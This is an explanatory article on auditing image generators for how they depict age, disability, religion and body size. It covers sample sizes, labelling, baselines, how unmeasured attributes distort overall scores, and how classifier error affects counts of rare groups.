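# Auditing image generators for how they show age, disability, religion and body size

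## How an image generator is audited for representation

An image generator, also called a text-to-image model, produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Most prompts leave out many details that the picture must show. For example, "photo of a gardener" does not specify the gardener's age, build or clothes, so the generator supplies them. An audit for representation systematically tests what the generator supplies. The auditor generates many images, labels the people in them and compares the result with a stated baseline. Academic groups run such audits, and developers sometimes do. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives shares by gender, race and skin tone. The company's later *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) cover safety filters but give no figures on who appears in the images.

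### Where the defaults come from

An image generator learns which sights go with which words by training on captioned pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes training on images and captions from public and licensed sources. If most pictures captioned "gardener" show middle-aged men, the word will tend to produce middle-aged men. It may well produce a higher share of them than the training data contained, because the network favours the most probable look for a word. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Sambandham and colleagues (2026), cites a case where women made up 25% of the engineers in the training data but about 10% of the engineers generated. Filtering the data can also amplify bias. *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), recounts that this happened when OpenAI tried to filter explicit pictures out of the training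 data for DALL·E 2.

The text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, also contributes to bias because it has learned associations of its own. In an experiment in *Bias Begets Bias* (2024), researchers trained a small generator on a balanced set of pictures but gave it a biased encoder. Women made up 60% of its nurses, 50% of its "persons" and 45% of its philosophers. With 200 images of each, only the figure for nurses is clearly outside what chance would produce.

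Many recent generators also use a language model, which follows hidden instructions from the developer to interpret or expand the user's prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared eight generators and found stronger demographic skew in those with a language model. Those generators also differ in other ways, so a test within a single system is more informative. In that test, removing the hidden instructions weakened the gender associations in the encoded prompt. An audit therefore tests a whole product in one configuration, and its result may not apply to the same image model behind different instructions.

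### The five steps

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a generator shows older people at work. The example is imaginary, and so are its figures.

1. Write the prompts. The auditor settles on "photo of a gardener", which leaves age open.
2. Generate many images per prompt. Each picture starts from random noise, so a single one reveals no tendency. The auditor makes 100.
3. Label the people shown. Thirty of the gardeners look under 30, 62 look between 30 and 59, and 8 look 60 or over.
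4. Choose a baseline. National statistics put 22% of working gardeners at 60 or over.
5. Compute the gap: 8 minus 22, or −14 percentage points.

With 100 images the margin of error around that 8% is about 5 points either way, so chance does not explain the gap.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, followed the same steps for perceived gender. They wrote five wordings for each of 20 occupations and tested them on four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of generators that anyone can download. They generated 20 images per wording, which gave 100 per occupation in each version and 8,000 in all. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labelled each person as a man or a woman, and they compared the shares with an even split and with the US workforce. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. In one version, women were 17% of the teachers shown, compared with 74% of real elementary teachers,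 a gap of −57 points.

An audit needs many images to support precise claims. With 100 images, the margin of error is up to 9.8 percentage points. *DALL-Eval* (2022), an early audit, used nine images per prompt, which raises the margin to roughly 33 points. That is too wide to be useful for any single prompt and is tolerable only when the auditor pools many prompts. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generates only eight images per prompt but uses 47,040 prompts.

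Wording also matters, but its effect is easy to overstate. In Gupta and Brown's data, the share of men across the five wordings had a standard deviation of 9.6 points in the oldest version and 13.3 in the newest. But chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 11 points between samples of twenty images from an evenly mixed occupation.

### Neutral and identity prompts

A neutral prompt, such as "photo of a gardener", names no group, while an identity prompt, such as "photo of a blind gardener", does. *DALL-Eval* paired the two kinds by prompting for "a person who works as" a given profession and also for "a man" and "a woman" in that profession.

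Auditors use neutral prompts, which OpenAI calls "under-specified", to see who appears by default. OpenAI ran each of its prompts 20 times. For prompts about a single person, 79% of the people generated were men. Only 46% of those prompts produced more than one gender across their 20 pictures, which the overall share of men does not show.

Neutral prompts reveal little about how a generator depicts a group it rarely shows. If none of 100 generated gardeners is blind, the auditor needs an identity prompt, such as "a blind gardener", to get pictures to examine. The auditor can then check whether the generator followed the prompt, which Luo and colleagues score, and what other traits appear with the named attribute. Park and colleagues found that naming one attribute tends to increase the skew in others. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, though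 the prompt didn't mention race or hair color. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion XL made people of any given race look alike.

Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, had 27 generators draw people from 14 racial, ethnic and national categories. The prompts named the category but did not mention looks. Three programs trained on human judgements then scored the faces for attractiveness. The highest-ranked group varied between programs, but all three ranked Nigerian faces last.

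An audit needs both prompts that name a trait and prompts that leave it out, because a generator may draw a convincing 70-year-old gardener on request but never produce one when the prompt only asks for a gardener.

### Labels record what a viewer perceives

A generated person has no birth date, faith or diagnosis, so every label in an audit records a perceived attribute. Luccioni and colleagues point out that these figures have no inherent gender or ethnicity, only features that viewers interpret as social markers. If an audit counts "eight older gardeners", for example, it means that eight gardeners looked 60 or over to the person or model that labelled them. Labels often rely on a visible marker such as grey hair, a wheelchair or a headscarf, and an audit can't label a characteristic that has no such marker.

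The cheapest and fastest way to label the images is with a classifier, a program such as DeepFace that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of categories. Auditors can also improvise a classifier from CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors whose similarity can be computed. The auditor writes a phrase for each category, and each image gets the label of the most similar phrase. When Luo and colleagues checked CLIP against human annotators on 1,000 generated images, it agreed with the annotators on sex in 87% of cases and on age in 38%, while random guessing among the three age bands would have agreed in about 33%. If no usable classifier exists for an attribute, an audit that relies on classifiers leaves that attribute out and bases its overall verdict on the others.

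Human coders can label any attribute they can see. In a content analysis they follow a written codebook, which ideally lets them record doubt. In *Analyzing Quality, Bias, and Performance in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), for example, the five evaluators could mark a person's race or gender as "uncertain". Inter-rater agreement is how often independent coders give the same label. It is often reported as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The correction for chance matters most for rare attributes. If two coders each find 8 older gardeners among the 100 and agree on 96 images, their agreement looks close to perfect, but they would agree on about 85 by chance, and kappa is 0.73. Gupta and Brown had one author check 50 of DeepFace's labels, and the author agreed with 48. They acknowledge that a single reviewer yields no inter-rater figure.

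A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words. The auditor can ask it any question, such as "Does this person look 60 or over?", so the audit is not limited to a fixed list of categories. The auditor still needs to test whether the answers are reliable.

Whether people or software rate the images can reverse a finding. Alvero and colleagues compared the attractiveness of faces from successive versions of Midjourney, a commercial generator, with that of photographs of real people. In the automated scores, the generated faces' advantage shrank from 0.88 standard deviations to 0.36. In the human ratings, it grew over the same versions from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers trust the human ratings for claims about how attractive people find the faces, which seems right, since the automated scores correlated only moderately with them.

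### Three baselines

In their survey, Smith and colleagues sort the baselines in use into demographic parity (equal shares for every group), proportional representation (shares that match a real population) and performance parity (equal image quality across groups). For the imaginary gardeners, the first two baselines lead to different conclusions.

| Apparent age | Generated | Equal shares | Workforce | Gap from equal shares | Gap from workforce |
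|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 30% | 33% | 25% | −3 | +5 |
| 30 to 59 | 62% | 33% | 53% | +29 | +9 |
| 60 or over | 8% | 33% | 22% | −25 | −14 |

Young gardeners are slightly underrepresented by one standard and overrepresented by the other. Equal shares require no statistics, but the target depends on how the auditor divides the categories. Using four age bands instead of three lowers it from 33% to 25%. Equal shares also suit some attributes badly. They would require a wheelchair in half of all pictures, which hardly anyone would defend.

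Population shares avoid that problem, but the auditor has to choose which population to use. The word "cleaner" in Gupta and Brown's prompts covers both janitors, 29% of whom are women in US statistics, and housekeeping cleaners, 89% of whom are women. The generators produced 8 to 20% women, so they underrepresent women by either figure, but the gap could be anywhere from 9 to 81 percentage points. For many prompts, no population figure exists. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) gives the example of "a friendly person", for which the auditor can only declare a target. Another objection is moral, that matching the workforce reproduces whatever exclusion shaped it.

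Equal image quality means that the generator draws each group equally well, regardless of how often the group appears. If 95 of 100 pictures of "a 30-year-old gardener" match the prompt and have no visible defects, but only 80 of 100 pictures of "a 70-year-old gardener" do, the gap is 15 percentage points.

None of these baselines establishes how large a gap is acceptable. Smith and colleagues found that audits commonly measure how far a generator is from a stated ideal without setting a limit at which it fails. OpenAI does not claim that any single balance is "correct".

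The formula for the gap deserves the same scrutiny as the baseline. A difference in percentage points is easy to read, but benchmarks often compress several groups into one score. Luo and colleagues treat the generated shares as a vector **p** and the baseline shares as a vector **q**, and compute

S = ½ · ( **p**·**q** / (|**p**| |**q**|) + 1 ),

which they report on a scale up to 100. Shares are never negative, so S cannot fall below 50. The imaginary generator, set against the workforce, scores 98.5, although it shows older gardeners at little more than a third of their real share. Had it drawn none at all (33% young, 67% middle-aged), it would still score about 97. A small group can vanish from the pictures and barely move a summary of this kind.

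### Representational harm

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a system can harm a social group. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives the group's members of opportunities or resources, such as jobs or loans. Representational harm occurs when the system's output affects people's beliefs about the group and, through them, the group's standing in society.

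An audit examines only a generator's output. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language systems, defines representational harm as the real-world effect of what a system does. To show such an effect, a researcher has to study viewers. Alvero and colleagues did this with 570 US adults who rated job applicants. Participants who had seen generated faces, chosen for their high attractiveness ratings, rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy than participants who had not. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The study covers one attribute in one setting, so it does not show that every gap found in an audit is harmful.

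Different faults in the pictures require different checks. Absence means that a group rarely or never appears, which an auditor can detect by counting the people generated in response to neutral prompts. A stereotype is an oversimplified picture of a group, such as older gardeners who are always shown stooped and alone. To find it, the auditor has to label posture, setting and who else is present, as well as age. Inaccurate depiction means that the generator draws something incorrectly, such as a hearing aid stuck to a cheek, and only a labeller who knows what it should look like will notice.

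For *Going PLACES* (2026), people from the Global South probed generators with prompts from their own regions. The most common failure was inaccurate depiction. The generators depicted culturally significant objects incorrectly or replaced them with their nearest Western equivalents. *Going PLACES* classes this as erasure, a term other writers use for absence. A participant from Karnataka, in southern India, found that "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies.

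Katzman and colleagues warn that reducing one of these harms can aggravate another. For example, a developer could close the gap in the audit by raising the share of older gardeners from 8% to 22%, but if the fourteen added images all showed the same stooped man, they would reinforce a stereotype of older people.

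## How attributes without a classifier drop out of the result

Suppose the auditor of the imaginary gardeners had skipped age. DeepFace sorts the 100 faces by gender and into a few racial categories. Both sets of shares are close to the workforce statistics, so the auditor concludes that the generator represents gardeners fairly. Even if the counts are accurate, that conclusion is wrong, because the same pictures underrepresent gardeners aged 60 or over.

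Coverage bias is the distortion in an audit's overall verdict when the auditor measures only the attributes that software can classify. Whether it occurs depends on what the auditor claims. Gupta and Brown measured perceived gender and drew conclusions about gender, so the attributes they left out don't distort those conclusions. The bias arises when an auditor finds no large gap in gender or race and reports that there is no large gap overall.

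People can drop out of the result in three ways. The auditor may leave out an attribute, such as body size. The auditor may include an attribute but use categories that exclude some people, such as only "man" and "woman" for gender. Or a picture may not show that a person belongs to a group, as with people who have epilepsy.

### What missing attributes do to an average

The generator in this example and its figures are invented. The table gives the absolute value of each gap as a fraction, so 0.02 means 2 percentage points.

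| Attribute | Gap | Measured in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.02 | Yes |
| Race | 0.04 | Yes |
| Age | 0.30 | No |
| Disability | 0.16 | No |
| Religious dress | 0.10 | No |
| Body size | 0.40 | No |

The two measured gaps average 0.03, and all six average 1.02 / 6 = 0.17. Suppose the auditor passes any generator with an average gap of 0.05 or less. That limit resembles the tolerance in an audit cited by Smith and colleagues, in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce statistics. The invented generator passes if the average covers only the two measured attributes, but fails if it covers all six. It would also fail on any one of the unmeasured attributes alone.

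The error in the average depends on the share of attributes left out (u) and the difference between the average measured gap (M) and the average unmeasured gap (U).

error = u × (M − U) = 4/6 × (0.03 − 0.24) = −0.14

Leaving attributes out therefore has little effect on the average if the unmeasured gaps are about as large as the measured ones, but the auditor can't know that without measuring them. If a gap can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average over all six attributes could be anything from 0.01 to 0.68, given the two measured gaps. There is also reason to expect the unmeasured gaps to be larger, because a developer who corrects a generator will usually work on the gaps that somebody has measured.

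An auditor could judge the generator by its largest gap instead of its average gap. Small gaps then no longer offset a large one, but the choice of attributes matters even more. The largest gap among the measured attributes is 0.04, while the largest among all six attributes is 0.40. Dropping an attribute can never increase the largest gap, so the result always stays the same or improves.

Smith and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have achieved fairness or certifies a generator should fix the acceptable gap in advance. The invented example is a reason to fix the list of attributes in advance too, because otherwise a generator can pass a strict limit when the auditor applies it to only two easy attributes.

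### Categories that leave people out

An audit can measure an attribute and still leave out some of the people it applies to. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan et al., 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that most work on gender bias did not consider how generators represent non-binary people. If a classifier must label each of 100 generated people "man" or "woman" and labels 50 as each, the measured gender gap is zero, whether ten of those people looked non-binary or none did.

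OpenAI used the same two genders in its 2025 figures for GPT-4o, along with seven racial categories: white, Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian. There is no category for Indigenous Americans or Pacific Islanders. If the generator draws them, they can only be counted in another group, so the table can't show whether it draws them at all.

Broad categories can hide a gap too. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) used three age categories, assigned by eye, which were young (up to early adolescence), adult and senior. The adult category covers everyone from the mid-teens to old age, so a generator that made every adult look 25 would get the same score as one that spread its adults evenly between 20 and 60.

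Disability has the most room for omissions of this kind because it covers so many conditions. *BiasConnect* (2025), a study of how biases interact, used a vision-language model to check whether each person was blind, wearing a hearing aid or in a wheelchair. It counted everyone else as "fit".

An audit might examine 100 pictures made from the prompt "photo of a disabled person". Fifty show people in wheelchairs, 5 show blind people with white canes, 5 show people with hearing aids, 15 show people with artificial legs, and 25 show no sign of disability. Even if the model answers every question correctly, the audit counts 60 disabled people and 40 "fit" ones, although 15 of those 40 have a visible artificial leg. The auditor would conclude that the generator failed to follow the prompt 40 times, when it had followed it in at least 15 of those cases.

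A fourth question would recover the people with artificial legs. No question about the picture would settle the other 25.

### People whose group does not show

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of stereotyped defaults, checks which attributes a picture can show at all. Each of its test units sets up a contrast within an attribute. Two models, Qwen and GPT, judged which side of the contrast a picture showed. Qwen recognised both sides in 53% of the gender units, and GPT in 44%. For disability, the figures were 6% and 4%.

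The researchers also gave the judges pictures made from neutral prompts. For gender, Qwen answered "neither" in 27% of cases and GPT in 44%. For disability, the rates were 87% and 96%. "Neither" can also be the right answer when a unit contrasts two racial groups and the picture shows someone from a third, which may explain why the rates for race were as high as 52% and 67%. But disability failed both checks with both judges, as did socioeconomic status, sexual orientation and nationality. The benchmark lists disability separately from the attributes it treats as recoverable.

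Some of these failures may come from the generator or the judge. But a condition such as autism isn't visible in an image, so even a better judge couldn't detect it. An auditor who labels everyone without a visible marker as non-disabled is reporting missing information as a finding.

It also distorts the comparison with a baseline. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of a population has a disability but only 4% has one that a stranger would notice in a photograph. A generator that gives 4% of its people a visible marker has a gap of 0.16 against the first figure and no gap against the second. The 0.16 for disability in the invented example above could arise this way. A developer who tried to close that gap by adding wheelchairs would show visible disabilities at five times their real frequency. An audit of pictures therefore needs a baseline that counts only visible disabilities,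 and few population statistics are likely to provide one.

A case can also drop out because the generator refuses the prompt. Smith and colleagues cite a system that was asked for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder and returned a warning about its content policy. A refusal leaves no picture to label, so the result omits the case unless the auditor counts refusals separately.

### What published audits cover

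Smith and colleagues' systematic review of English-language papers written between 2022 and 2025 gives the best overview of which attributes researchers measure. They sort the papers by method, and the range of attributes differs noticeably between methods. In user studies, participants who looked at pictures and discussed them raised gender, race, age and disability, as well as topics such as occupation and culture. Researchers who counted people by hand mostly compared occupations and fields of study with workforce or enrolment statistics.

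Audits that used automatic labels typically covered two genders and a set of skin tones, and those that looked at combinations of attributes usually covered only gender and race. Studies that analysed the vectors that represent prompts and images dealt mainly with gender and race or skin tone. Work that used vision-language tools began to include disability and personality traits, while benchmarks concentrated on gender, race and age. None of these groups of studies focused on religion or body size.

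That pattern is only loose evidence that the available software narrows what an audit covers. The review lists the attributes typical of each method but doesn't count how many papers measured each attribute. Its search terms centred on bias, fairness and representation, so it may have missed studies of topics such as ageing or fatness that use different terms.

Missing software can't be the whole explanation either. For *A Friendly Face* (2023), human annotators labelled pictures from three generators and were told to record only perceived, surface characteristics. They could have recorded headscarves or body size without a classifier, but the form covered gender, skin colour and age. Such omissions seem to come partly from habit and partly from the same reasons that nobody has built classifiers for some attributes or that companies have withdrawn them.

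Older reviews show the same concentration on gender and skin tone. In the 36 papers Wan and colleagues collected, most of the work dealt with these two attributes and very little with geography and culture, the only other dimension in their survey. *Bias in Text-to-Image Generative AI Models*, a review of studies from 2020 to July 2025, summarises its findings in terms of men, women, and lighter- and darker-skinned people.

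Individual audits and benchmarks vary more in which attributes they cover. *Ethical-Lens* (2024), which deals with misuse of openly available generators, tests for bias using 13 identities, all drawn from gender, race and age. The table shows how many of the six attributes in the invented example each work covers, treating race, nationality and skin tone as one attribute.

| Work | Attributes covered | Number out of six |
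|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Brown | Gender | 1 |
| Alvero and colleagues | Sex; race, ethnicity or nationality | 2 |
| *A Friendly Face* | Gender, skin colour, age | 3 |
| *Ethical-Lens* | Gender, race, age | 3 |
| *Hidden Bias in the Machine* | Gender, race, age, body type, religion | 5 |
| *IMPLICIT-Bench* | Gender, race, age, disability, religion, physical appearance | 6 |

An audit can generate many images and still cover few demographic attributes. Alvero and colleagues generated 51,300 images, but the only demographic terms in their prompts were for sex and race, ethnicity or nationality, which suited their question about attractiveness.

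Results that cover every attribute can also be misleading when some attributes have few units. *IMPLICIT-Bench* has 428 units for race and 370 for gender, but only 67 for religion, 37 for age, 18 for disability and 14 for physical appearance, its nearest equivalent to body size. If each unit counts as one observation, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for gender, 23 for disability and 26 for physical appearance. For the attributes with the fewest units, only a very large difference between two generators would be detectable.

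Pooling makes this worse. If an auditor weighted the invented generator's gaps by these numbers of units, the average would be 0.054 instead of 0.17, even though it included all six attributes. *IMPLICIT-Bench* avoids this error in its visibility check by reporting each attribute separately. However, its categories come from older datasets, and it may have inherited the imbalance from them too, without anyone reconsidering what to measure.

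### What developers report

Academic audits take time, and the generators change quickly. Alvero and colleagues included OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 in an audit dated October 2026. By mid-November, both companies had newer models in use. OpenAI had released Images 2.6, and Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reported that Google was moving its Pics editor to version 2.1. So when a model comes out, the obvious place for figures on who appears in its pictures is the developer's own documentation, usually called a system card or model card.

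Of the cards discussed here, OpenAI's addendum of March 2025 gives the fullest figures, which cover gender, race and skin tone. In pictures of individuals, 67% of the people looked white, down from 90% with DALL·E 3, and 59% had light skin, also down from 90%. OpenAI concluded that the new generator showed less bias than DALL·E 3 "across all of our metrics". The claim is properly limited to what OpenAI measured, but it is easy to repeat without that limit. The card gives no figures for age, disability, religion or body size.

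OpenAI did have a classifier that could distinguish children from adults. The same addendum says it sorts uploaded pictures into those with a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or neither. In a test on close to 4,000 images, it found 97% of the photorealistic children, and 80% of the images it labelled that way were correct. OpenAI built it for child safety and tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, which would make it a poor tool for counting. It also can't tell a 30-year-old from a 70-year-old. Still, it shows that a developer may have a classifier related to an attribute and not use it to measure representation.

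OpenAI's later cards have no such figures. The closest thing in the card for Images 2.5 is a test with prompts designed to produce hateful pictures, in which the more detailed of two versions let a violating image through 0.36% of the time. That test concerns deliberate misuse, so a generator could block every hateful picture and still never draw a woman over 60 unless the user asked for one. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance as the topics of the card for Images 2.6, and does not mention representation. Users make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

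Google's cards are similar. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) says that specialised teams evaluated "representation", but it names no attributes and gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), on the model also known as Nano Banana Pro, reports no demographic attribute. Neither does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), although it gives 13 quality scores for each of ten models or settings, including one for edits based on doodles. It refers readers to the underlying language model's card for more on ethics and safety.

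Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) lists "high-fidelity portraits" among the model's strengths and describes the output as visually diverse, referring to styles and compositions. The card gives no figures on the people in the portraits. Its list of common risks includes violence, sexual content, public figures and trademarks, but not demographic bias.

A company may well run tests that it doesn't publish, as the Imagen 4 card implies, but outsiders can't check the results or tell which attributes were left out. For these later models, the published record omits gender and race as well as the attributes that are harder to classify.

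### The case for starting with gender and race

An auditor with a limited budget can defend the usual choice of gender and race. Researchers understand these attributes better than the others, official statistics often break occupations down by both, and discrimination on either ground affects a great many people. Measuring two attributes reliably may be more useful than measuring six poorly. Labeling can also be intrusive. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* urges care with religion because it is deeply personal and because beliefs and practices vary widely.

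Part of the argument for leaving these attributes out is the number of images needed to test them. Alvero and colleagues combined 14 demographic terms, two sexes and eight occupations, with five images for each combination, for a total of 1,120 images per generator. Adding two options each for age, disability, religious dress and body size, and testing every combination, would multiply that by 16, to 17,920.

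That calculation applies only if the auditor wants to prompt for every combination. To see who appears by default, the auditor can use the pictures already made. An auditor who generated 100 gardeners to count men and women can also label the same pictures for apparent age and body size, and the labelling is the only extra work. If no program can label them reliably, human coders could label a sample.

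Choosing attributes because they are "best understood" is harder to justify than it looks, because how well an attribute is understood depends partly on what researchers chose to study earlier. Researchers study attributes that already have labels, build benchmarks from those studies, and reuse the same categories in later benchmarks. If audits left out attributes because they were poorly understood, those attributes would stay poorly understood.

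The claim that gender and race are the most consequential is stronger, but none of the audits described here compares the harm from gaps in different attributes. The experiment in which Alvero and colleagues found an effect on ratings of job applicants tested attractiveness, not gender or race. Even if both do matter more, an auditor would have to say how much more. For the invented generator to meet the limit of 0.05 on all six attributes, gender and race would each have to count 19 times as much as age, disability, religious dress or body size. Few people would openly defend that weighting, but leaving the other four attributes out is more extreme because it gives them no weight.

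Smith and colleagues found that researchers mostly don't justify their fairness targets, and they ask authors to explain why they chose a target and what it trades away. It makes sense to ask the same about the choice of attributes. Limited money and unreliable labels are good reasons to measure gender and race first, but not to call a generator fair based on those two alone. For the invented generator, an accurate summary would be "gender 0.02, race 0.04; age, disability, religious dress and body size not measured", with no overall score.

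## Why classifiers for these attributes are unreliable or refused

An auditor will find few ready-made classifiers for age, disability, religion and body size. Many of these attributes don't show in a picture. When one does show, a classifier often makes too many mistakes to count a small group accurately. Some researchers and companies also think nobody should build such classifiers, however well they work.

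Better software can reduce classification errors, but it can't identify a person's religion from an image that shows no sign of it. It also doesn't resolve objections to the classifier itself, because people who object would be more worried by a program that reliably identified members of a religious minority than by one that failed.

### What a picture does not show

A developer might build a classifier for religion by collecting photographs of people who have stated their faith and training a program to predict that stated faith. Belief isn't visible, so the program has to rely on whatever accompanies it in those photographs. This may be a headscarf, a turban or a cross on a chain, but it may equally be skin colour or the kind of street in the background.

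Suppose 1,000 of the photographs show Muslim women, 400 of whom wear a headscarf. A program that detected every headscarf would miss the other 600. It would also count as Muslim Christian women who cover their hair and anyone who wore a scarf against the cold. The developer could adjust the program to find more of the 600, but many of the remaining clues are signs of ethnicity, so the audit would be measuring ethnicity a second time under the label of religion.

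Disability is also hard to classify because many conditions have no visible signs. A program can detect a wheelchair, but not whether the person using it has a lifelong condition or a broken leg. Health in general is no easier to classify, since diabetes and heart disease rarely change how a person looks in a photograph.

A person in a generated image has no faith or diagnosis, so a classifier can correctly identify only visible markers. Its categories should therefore be "headscarf" and "no headscarf" instead of "Muslim" and "not Muslim". The audit loses little by using the narrower labels, because people who look at the image also see only the marker.

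Age and body size do show in most pictures. Programs can estimate age from a face, but they make errors. For body size, even agreeing on the categories is hard.

### Why rare attributes suffer most

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of people with a marker whom it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of people without the marker whom it labels correctly. Suppose a wheelchair classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a generator shows 2% of people in wheelchairs. Among 10,000 images, 200 show a wheelchair user, and the classifier flags 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490 images. In total it flags 670 images, or 6.7%, and 73% of those flags are false.

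For any true share, the calculation is

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The same classifier gives these results as the attribute becomes rarer:

| True share | Reported share | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 18% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 92% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |

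A classifier's missed cases and false alarms partly cancel out when half the people shown have the marker. But if the marker is rare, there are few cases to miss, and nearly every image could produce a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the reported share stays close to 5% whether the generator shows the marker rarely or never.

This error hides the generator's under-representation of disabled people. Suppose again that 4% of the population has a visible disability, and that wheelchairs are the only marker. The generator in the example shows half that share, a gap of −2 percentage points. Using the classifier's figure of 6.7%, the auditor calculates a gap of +2.7 points and concludes that the generator shows disabled people too often.

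Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, found this pattern in real output, although they studied gender, which is not a rare attribute. They generated about 2,000 faces with Stable Diffusion, using four neutral prompts that all began "A photo with the face of". They then compared hand-assigned labels with those from CLIP, which had recognised 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men in a test on real photographs.

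| End of the prompt | Women, by hand | Women, by CLIP | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 1.5% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 5.7% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 6.6% |
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 9.1% |

Every row uses the same classifier, but its relative error grows as the share of women falls. By the formula above, a classifier this accurate would put a group's share at 4.4% when the true share is 2%. Classifiers for disability are unlikely to be this accurate, and CLIP makes mistakes with assistive devices.

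Errors of this size also cast doubt on claims of progress. The reported relative improvements from three earlier methods for making generators fairer, one of them by Teo and Cheung's group, were 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%. When Teo and colleagues tested face generators with the classifier used for the 2.35% figure, the smallest measurement error for gender was 4.98%.

### Correcting the count

An auditor who knows the sensitivity and specificity can run the calculation backwards:

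true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the wheelchairs, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%.

Teo and colleagues derived the same correction and tested it on hand-labelled images. Of the faces from StyleGAN2, an older generator that works without prompts, 64.2% were women. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% estimated the share at 61.0%, and the correction raised that to 63.8%. For the four Stable Diffusion prompts, the correction cut the average relative error from 5.75% to 0.44%.

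Those groups were large. With a rare attribute, the result depends heavily on knowing the specificity exactly. Suppose the wheelchair classifier reports 6.7% and the auditor tries slightly different values:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.3% |

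An error of one percentage point in the specificity shifts the estimated share by more than one point, and an error of two points can make it negative. Even a ten-point error in the sensitivity hardly changes the estimate. The auditor needs roughly 1,800 hand-labelled images of people without the marker to measure a specificity of about 0.95 to within one point.

The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 300 images, the margin of error around the reported 6.7% is about 2.8 points, and dividing by 0.85 widens it to 3.3. The corrected share is then 2% plus or minus 3.3 points, so the auditor can't rule out that the generator never draws a wheelchair. If human coders labelled the same 300 images without mistakes, the margin would be about 1.6 points. The worse the classifier, the more the division widens the margin. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, as they do when the classifier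 guesses at random, the formula divides by zero.

Even exact accuracy figures help only if they apply to the images in the audit. Teo and colleagues measured accuracy on real photographs and found that it carried over well to generated faces. It may not carry over to a wheelchair drawn with one wheel missing. Accuracy may also vary with the prompt, because a classifier could mistake a gardener's wheelbarrow or an office worker's wheeled chair for a wheelchair. An auditor comparing occupations would then need a separate specificity for each.

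The correction also can't recover people whose group doesn't show. If 20% of a population is disabled and 4% visibly so, a perfect detector of visible markers has a sensitivity of 0.20 for disability as a whole. Dividing the 4% by 0.20 gives 20%, a sensible estimate for photographs of that population. But generated images have no real people behind them, so the same calculation would add 16 disabled people in every 100 whom the images don't show and who don't exist.

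### Checking by hand, and finding nothing

People can remove the false alarms by checking only the images that the classifier flagged. In the example with 10,000 images, coders would look at 670, discard 490 and keep 180. That gives a share of 1.8%, close to the true 2%, for about a fifteenth of the labelling needed to check every image. But this wouldn't find the 20 wheelchair users whom the classifier missed. To estimate how many it missed, coders would have to check a sample of the unflagged images, and they might well find none.

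If none of n independent images shows the marker, its true share could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true share is p, the probability that all n images lack the marker is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If 300 images show no wheelchair, the true share could still be as high as about 1%. With 100 images it could be as high as about 3%, and with 20 images about 14%. An auditor who generates 100 gardeners and sees no wheelchair can't conclude that the generator shows wheelchairs less often than a 2% baseline, because a generator that matched the baseline would still produce no wheelchairs 13% of the time.

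The rule also applies to the unflagged images. If coders check 300 of the 9,330 and find no wheelchair, up to 1% of the 9,330 could still show one. That is 93 images, more than half as many as the 180 already found, so a sample of 300 is too small here.

The rule assumes that the coders miss nothing. It is little use with a classifier's unchecked output, because a classifier with a specificity of 0.95 produces about 15 false positives in 300 images, so a count of zero will almost never occur.

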